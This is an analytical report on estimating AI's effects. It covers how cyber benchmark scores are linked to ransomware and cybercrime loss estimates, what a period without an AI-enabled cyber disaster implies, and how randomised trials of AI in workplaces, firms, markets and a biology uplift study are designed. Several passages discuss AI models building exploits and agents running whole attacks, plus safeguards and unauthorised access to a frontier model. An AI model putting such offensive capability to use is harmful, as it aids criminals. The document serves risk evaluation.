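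To add the effect of AI, Murray and colleagues gave experts the hardest benchmark task a model could complete and asked how a model that good would change each input. Nine human experts did this for the ransomware example, and a language model playing five different experts did it for the other eight scenarios. On the ransomware example, the simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human ones, but their estimates for quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. The human experts predicted a much larger increase in total losses than the simulated experts did, in some cases more than ten times as large.

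The simulated experts' range for yearly losses with the AI of late 2025 was $9 million to $1.7 billion. The step from measured benchmark scores to losses relied entirely on judgement, and some of the links are weak. Lacking a better measure, Murray and colleagues tied success in ransom negotiations to a benchmark called Cybench, partly because it contains cryptography puzzles. Leading models have since reached about 93% on Cybench, according to Anterola and colleagues, so it can no longer measure much further improvement.

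Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions. The calculation is still useful because people who disagree about the total have to say which input they dispute.

### When another step sets the limit

If AI raises the success rate of one step from 50% to 100%, an attempt succeeds 12.8% of the time instead of 6.4%, and the expected loss doubles from $102 million to $205 million. Any further increase would have to come from the other eight steps.

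Even the doubling holds only if gangs can make as many attempts as before. To estimate a gang's workload, Murray and colleagues assumed that half of all attempts fail after one day's work, a quarter take five days and a quarter take ten, for an average of 4.25 days. If AI prevents all the early failures and attempts then split evenly between five and ten days, the average rises to 7.5 days. A gang with the same staff could then make 113 attempts a year instead of 200. Its successful attacks would rise from 12.8 to 14.5, or 13%, and the total loss would rise to about $116 million.

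If AI agents also take over the later work, staff time stops being the limit and losses could more than double. Anterola and colleagues make a similar point about their own estimates. Once agents can run whole attacks, the number of attacks may depend on the agents rather than the number of criminals, so a calculation based on past numbers would be too low.

Anterola and colleagues also estimate that damage would rise by $67.9 billion a year worldwide if anyone could use a model as capable as Mythos Preview through a public interface. About 73% of the increase would come from low-skill, high-volume crime such as phishing, which has little to do with the exploit-building that set Mythos Preview apart. They assumed this split and most of the other inputs, and they also assumed that AI gives defenders no help. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra low-skill crime, the increase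 would fall to $30.7 billion.

### What loss figures can attribute to AI

An extra $67.9 billion in losses probably wouldn't show up in crime statistics. Anterola and colleagues estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in losses worldwide each year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That range is too wide to make a 14% increase noticeable. Reported losses are more exact but cover only a small part of the total. The FBI recorded $16.6 billion in losses for 2024, all reported by people who filed a complaint.

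Losses also change a great deal for reasons other than AI, so a rise or fall in losses is weak evidence about AI's effect. The Casualty Actuarial Society's article reports that annual insured losses rose from $500 million in 2019 to at least $4 billion as ransomware spread in the early 2020s, before AI could do much hacking. In a survey that Murray and colleagues cite, the average cost of recovering from a ransomware attack fell by nearly half between 2024 and 2025, while AI's cyber abilities were improving quickly.

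The jump in recorded flaws in April and May 2026 is easier to connect to AI, because these organisations were using AI to search their code at the time. But it is a count of flaws found, not of attacks, so we can't tell from it whether defenders were removing flaws that criminals would otherwise have used or publishing them faster than users could install the fixes.

### "No disaster yet"

Epoch AI describes a common argument that the warnings about Mythos Preview must have been a false alarm. The argument is that OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, and no cyber catastrophe followed.

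This was weak evidence when Epoch AI discussed it in June. GPT-5.5 had been out for only seven weeks, and it was worse at building exploits than the version of Mythos Preview that Glasswing members received. OpenAI had added safeguards and a separate access programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview itself was available only to selected organisations, although there were reports of unauthorised access. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, but with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Meanwhile, defenders were repairing flaws. If these measures worked, a disaster would have been unlikely even if the warnings were right.

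The more likely a disaster would have been if the danger were real, the more a period without one should lower someone's confidence that the danger is real. Suppose someone starts out thinking the danger is equally likely to be real or a false alarm, and that a false alarm would mean no disaster. The table gives the probability they should assign to the danger being real after such a period.

| Months without a disaster | If a real danger meant a 10% chance each month | If safeguards cut that chance to 1% |
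|---|---|---|
| 2 | 45% | 49% |
| 12 | 22% | 47% |
| 24 | 7% | 44% |

In the right-hand column, two quiet years barely change the estimate of how dangerous the model would be without safeguards. They are better evidence that releasing it with its safeguards was reasonably safe.

The left-hand column matters for people who are worried about AI, because they can't keep citing safeguards to explain the absence of a disaster once those safeguards are gone. Anthropic expects many companies to develop models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. If such models become available to everyone without effective safeguards, and two years then pass with no disaster, the predictions of catastrophe were probably wrong, or defenders adapted better than expected. The test scores could still have accurately measured what the models could do.

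Cybercrime can also do a lot of damage without any single attack that people would call a catastrophe. Most of the harm in Anterola and colleagues' estimate comes from a very large number of small crimes, which together could cost tens of billions of dollars a year.

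## Studies and models that can support a system-level claim

Researchers can't randomly assign a new AI system to criminals worldwide and measure the damage, so claims about total cybercrime losses will probably always depend on a model that links test results to losses. Economic claims are easier to test directly. Researchers can randomly give AI to whole firms or local markets and measure sales, profits or employment. These trials cost more than timing people on a task, and each design misses effects on anyone outside the firms or markets it compares.

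| What researchers randomise | What they can measure | Main cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | Changes in one person's work | The employer has to withhold the tool from some staff | Changes that need the whole team |
| Teams | Sharing and coordination within a team | Many more participants | Effects on other teams |
| Firms | Sales, profits and hiring | Hundreds or thousands of firms | Sales taken from rivals |
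| Local markets | Competition, wages and prices | Dozens or hundreds of separate markets | Effects that cross market boundaries |
| The date on which each group gets the tool | Any of the above, for a while | A delay for those who wait | Effects that appear after everyone has it |

### Workers and teams

Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, randomised 7,137 office workers at 66 large firms, half of whom could use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their existing email, document and meeting programs for six months. Those offered Copilot spent 1.3 fewer hours a week on email, out of nearly 12, though most of them didn't use it regularly. For people who used it in at least half the weeks, the researchers put the saving at 3.6 hours, or 31%. That estimate assumes less frequent use saved no time, and is too high if it saved some.

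Time in meetings didn't fall, even though workers used Copilot in meetings more than anywhere else. The estimate is precise enough to rule out an average saving of more than about a minute a week. Dillon and colleagues think this is because people can change their email habits on their own but need colleagues to agree to shorter meetings. But the trial is a poor test of what happens once those colleagues also have Copilot, because the typical participant had only one close coworker with it. Even in the half of the sample with the most coworkers using Copilot, only 37% of close colleagues had it on average.

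The researchers, several of whom work for Microsoft, had data on how people spent their time but no clear measure of productivity. Workers replied to about as many emails and finished about as many documents as before. The trial therefore shows that Copilot freed some time, but it does not show that the firms benefited.

Randomising whole teams would capture more of these effects. *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics* (2025) cites research by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which adding AI disrupted a team's coordination and could lower its performance. By contrast, a later experiment at a large company, described in *Generative AI Fuels Solo Entrepreneurship, but Teams Still Lead at the Top* (2026), suggests that teams may be better placed than individuals to benefit from AI.

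Team trials need more people because teammates' results tend to rise and fall together. Compared with a trial that randomises individuals, the number of participants has to grow by a factor of

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the size of a team and $\rho$ is the share of the variation in results that lies between teams. With teams of ten and a $\rho$ of 0.2, the trial needs 2.8 times as many people.

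### Staged roll-outs

Employers are often unwilling to withhold a useful tool for long. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes a trial in which Alibaba randomly gave an AI assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 new customer-service agents. The trial ran for four weeks in early 2024, and the day after it ended, Alibaba gave the assistant to everyone. That left no control group, so nobody could use the trial to find out whether the effect grew with experience or faded.

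A company can instead introduce a tool one group at a time, in random order, and compare those who have it with those still waiting. The comparison is weaker if managers choose the order. One study compared 5,172 customer-support agents during a staggered roll-out, though AI Native Landscape, a website that summarises AI research, calls it an RCT. The study's estimates depend on the assumption that agents who got the tool early would otherwise have followed the same trend as those who got it later.

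Longer roll-outs can also reveal changes in who works at the firm. In *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, Bloom and Moore (2026) are tracking sales, profits and worker departures at a large technology firm over several quarters. If one salesperson sells 80 units a month and another sells 120, average sales per worker rise from 100 to 120 when the first one leaves, even though nobody has improved.

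### Whole firms

Firm-level trials have to be large because revenue varies so much between firms. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect, each group needs roughly

$$n \approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

participants, where $\delta$ is the size of the effect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If AI cuts the time for a task by 40% and people's times vary by 30% of the average, nine people per group are enough. If AI raises revenue by 10% and revenue varies by 100% of the average, each group needs 1,600 firms. Data from before the trial can reduce these numbers.

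*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, tested AI advice on small businesses in Kenya. According to HBS AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*, a random half of 640 entrepreneurs got a GPT-4 adviser on WhatsApp, and the other half got standard business guides. The trial found no significant average effect on revenue and profit, but with about 320 firms in each group, it could easily have missed an average gain of 5%.

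The average also obscured differences between businesses. Those that had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the adviser, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. Both groups asked similar questions and got similar answers, so testing the quality of the advice would not have revealed this difference. The weaker businesses more often acted on generic suggestions, such as advertising or cutting prices, while the stronger ones picked advice that suited them, such as finding backup power for blackouts.

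Even these results cover only the firm. If a shop cuts its prices and earns less, part of the income it loses is money its customers save.

In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) randomly assigned 515 start-ups in a training programme of about ten weeks to a treatment or control group. Both groups got AI tools, credits to pay for AI use, and technical training. Founders in the treatment group also studied how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, while the control group attended ordinary workshops on entrepreneurship (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*).

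| Outcome | Effect of the case studies |
|---|---|
| Number of ways the firm used AI | +44% |
| Tasks completed | +12% |
| Chance of having paying customers | +18% |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Demand for outside investment | −39.5% |
| Demand for labour | No change |

These are large effects for a few workshops, and they support the argument that firms gain more from AI when they reorganise. The revenue figure needs some care, though. *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation*, the study plan registered in September 2025, listed revenue as a secondary outcome. The primary outcomes were the number of AI uses, an index of each venture's progress, and survival six months after the programme. Those six months had not yet passed when the paper came out in March 2026. The revenue gains were also largest among the top tenth of firms. One start-up went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue during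 the programme, and a few firms like that can raise a group's average a lot.

The figure for outside investment reflects founders' plans. *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, a summary of the trial, describes it as a $220,000 fall in the amount they were seeking. The summary also notes that young start-ups can reorganise far more easily than established corporations.

Larger and longer trials are under way. In *AI Adoption*, researchers plan to give 300 to 400 small firms a workshop alone, a workshop and an AI tool, or both plus nine months of consulting. This should help separate the effect of having AI from the effect of learning to use it. *Innovation Across Borders* covers about 5,000 firms and takes outcomes from company and credit records, so it doesn't depend on what owners remember or choose to report. By the formula above, a trial of that size could detect a revenue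 gain of about 8%.

### Final outcomes and whole markets

Researchers can also learn more from a cheaper trial by measuring outcomes through to the last stage, such as whether a job advert leads to a hire. Wiles and Horton's *Generative AI and labor market matching efficiency* reports a trial that randomly offered employers on an online job market an AI-written first draft of their job advert. Those employers spent 44% less time writing and were 19% more likely to post a job, but the number of hires didn't increase. If postings rise by 19% and hires stay the same, each posting is about 16% less likely to lead to a hire. Many of the extra adverts came from employers who weren't serious about hiring, and they wasted applicants' time.

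Sales are closer to what a retailer cares about than the time its staff save. *Generative AI and Firm Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports randomised trials in seven parts of an online retailer's business, involving millions of customers and products. Sales rose by between 0% and 16.3%, depending on where the company added AI. Adding the seven effects together would be a mistake, because a better product description and a better chatbot might win over the same customer. Some of the extra sales may also have been taken from other retailers.

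To measure the effects of competition, researchers have to randomise treatment across markets, as in the French job-search trial, where different areas offered help to different shares of jobseekers. *Designing Experiments to Measure Spillover Effects* (Baird, Bohren and colleagues, 2015) sets out the theory of such experiments. *Experimentation at Scale* (Muralidharan and Niehaus, 2017) found that most trials of development programmes in leading journals had been small, but that much larger ones were feasible and valuable. One reform of a public employment scheme in India, for example, changed market wages, land rents and the number of new firms. A government could test AI in the same way by subsidising it for none, half or all of the firms in different towns. This would work for hairdressers, who compete locally, but not for software companies that sell to the whole world.

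National records cover far more people than any trial, but without random assignment the cause of a change is harder to identify. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll data on millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found no economy-wide loss of jobs, but employment of people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed occupations. The same gap would appear if young workers' employment held steady in exposed occupations and grew by 23% in the others, so it doesn't mean that 19% of the exposed jobs disappeared. Problems unrelated to AI may also have affected the exposed occupations during this period.

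*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, by Humlum and Vestergaard, uses Danish data to rule out effects larger than 2% on earnings and hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, but the data cannot rule out effects of a fraction of one per cent.

### Building a linking model

When researchers can't run a trial on the larger unit, they need a linking model, an explicit set of assumptions and numbers that connects the task-level result to the system-level claim. Suppose a consultancy finds in a trial that AI cuts drafting time by 40%, and wants to know how many more reports it would finish in a year. It should write down every step from the time saved to the extra reports, including mundane ones such as whether staff will use the tool. It should give each step a number, a range and a source, and label any guesses.

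| Step | Best estimate | Range | Source | Increase in finished reports across that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of working time spent drafting | 20% | 18–22% | Timesheets | 1.5–1.8% |
| Share of drafting done with AI | 41% | 6–75% | Usage in Dillon and colleagues' trial | 0.2–3.0% |
| Time saved when staff use AI | 40% | 30–50% | The firm's trial | 1.2–2.1% |
| Share of saved time that goes into finished reports | 50% | 10–90% | Guess | 0.3–3.0% |

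Multiplying the best estimates gives an increase of about 1.6%. The last column shows how this result changes when one number varies across its range and the others stay fixed. The firm's trial contributes little of the uncertainty, so repeating it with more people would barely narrow the estimate. The firm would learn more from a month of data on how often staff use the tool and what they do with the time they save. The usage figures from Dillon and colleagues are only a rough substitute, because they give the share of weeks in which people used Copilot at all.

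Multiplying all the low values gives 0.03%, and multiplying all the high ones gives 7.4%. Both extremes are unlikely, because every estimate would have to be wrong in the same direction. Modellers usually pick a random value from each range, multiply the values, repeat this thousands of times, and report the range that contains 90% of the results. If the inputs are related, modellers should sample them jointly. For example, a well-run firm may both use AI more and make better use of the time it saves, so sampling those two inputs independently would give too narrow a range.

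The list of steps can also be wrong. If approvals are already the bottleneck, output won't rise, whatever the other numbers are. If faster drafting lets the firm sell a new kind of report, the gain could be well above 1.6%. Modellers should therefore vary the list of steps as well as the numbers.

Before running a trial, researchers should also register how each possible result would change their conclusion. The forecasters did something similar when they estimated the risk of an outbreak under several hypothetical trial results. Suppose a developer thinks its model is equally likely to double a novice's odds of success in the laboratory or to have no effect. If the model has no effect, the trial has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding a benefit.

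| Chance that the trial detects a real doubling | Probability of a doubling after a null result | Probability of a doubling after a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | 40% | 94% |
| 80% | 17% | 97% |

Active Site's biology trial had statistical power of 36%, given the low success rates it found. A null result from a trial with power that low should lower the developer's estimate only from 50% to 40%, which is little reason to relax safeguards. The developer can calculate this before recruiting anyone, and then decide whether to pay for a larger trial.

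### Standards for trials

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, by Christopher Kelly and colleagues, offers 33 guidelines for designing and judging trials of AI. Several would make it easier to build a linking model from the results. Under these guidelines, researchers should state in advance how they expect AI to produce the outcome, choose one main outcome suited to the decision at hand, test whether the result holds under other reasonable analyses, and state where readers should not apply it.

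Kelly and colleagues also advise researchers to choose the unit they randomise according to how participants affect one another, although none of the 33 guidelines specifically covers this. If teammates share what they learn, for example, researchers should randomise teams. If they randomise individuals, spillovers can hide part of the gain, and an ordinary analysis will make the result look more certain than it is.

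A more debatable guideline is to use a threshold of p < 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, for new claims about AI's effects. This reduces false alarms but requires about 70% more participants to keep the same chance of detecting a real effect. In a safety trial, missing a real danger may be much worse than a false alarm. Kelly and colleagues partly address this by telling researchers to treat p-values as degrees of evidence rather than as a pass or fail. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether following the guidelines improves research.

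Luca Righetti, who helped run Active Site's trial, drew five lessons from it in a post for METR. The first two are that AI companies release models too quickly to wait for long trials and that skilled staff are scarcer than money. The trial cost $1.9 million (about $12,400 per participant), which is comparable to the cost of a leading biology benchmark, but it took four people's full attention for over a year.

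The third lesson is that other threats will be harder to study. It is difficult to recruit teams of experts, and to define success when they are trying to make something new, so Righetti wants researchers to start piloting such studies now. Righetti also warns that trials can underestimate what a model makes possible. In the biology trial, 40% of participants never uploaded an image, though pictures of their experiments might have helped the AI find mistakes. The last lesson is that companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good safeguards take months to build.

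### Trials that finish after the models have changed

Four new leading models came out while the biology trial was running. Cirera's *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* describes a trial of AI tools for 600 informal businesses, and the final survey isn't due until 2027. A sceptic can fairly object that the results of large trials will always be about models most people have stopped using.

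Righetti proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker benchmark tests in between. Each trial would check whether the benchmarks still predict how people perform. Testing several models at once would add little to the cost, since most of the money goes to setup and recruitment. If the danger became more urgent, researchers could recruit continuously and give new participants each new model as it came out.

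This plan works only if a company can tighten its safeguards after release, which it can't do for a model that people have already downloaded. Righetti accepts that the plan also fails if the possible harm before the next trial is too great to tolerate.

Some results also stay useful for longer. The share of novices who succeed without AI is a baseline for later trials of any AI system. In the consultancy's linking model, a new AI system would change the time saved on each draft and probably how often staff use AI, but not the share of the week they spent drafting before they used it. The firm could repeat its short trial with every new system and measure the rest less often. It would still have to check how much of the time saved on drafts carries through to finished reports, because bottlenecks can offset a larger share of the gain as AI gets faster.

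### Two claims rewritten

Kim and colleagues conclude from the start-up trial that "AI improves firm performance and productivity even at its current capabilities". But both groups had AI, so the trial measured the effect of teaching founders where to use it. The evidence supports a narrower claim:

Among 515 young start-ups that already had AI tools and training, teaching founders how other companies had reorganised around AI led to 1.9 times as much revenue over about ten weeks. The most successful firms gained the most, and some of the gains may have come at competitors' expense.

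Someone who knew only the main result of the biology trial might write that AI doesn't help novices to make biological weapons. Active Site's evidence supports only this:

In an eight-week trial, AI models from mid-2025 gave novices no significant advantage over the internet alone in completing three laboratory tasks related to building a virus. A very large benefit is unlikely, but AI could still have more than doubled the novices' chance of success.
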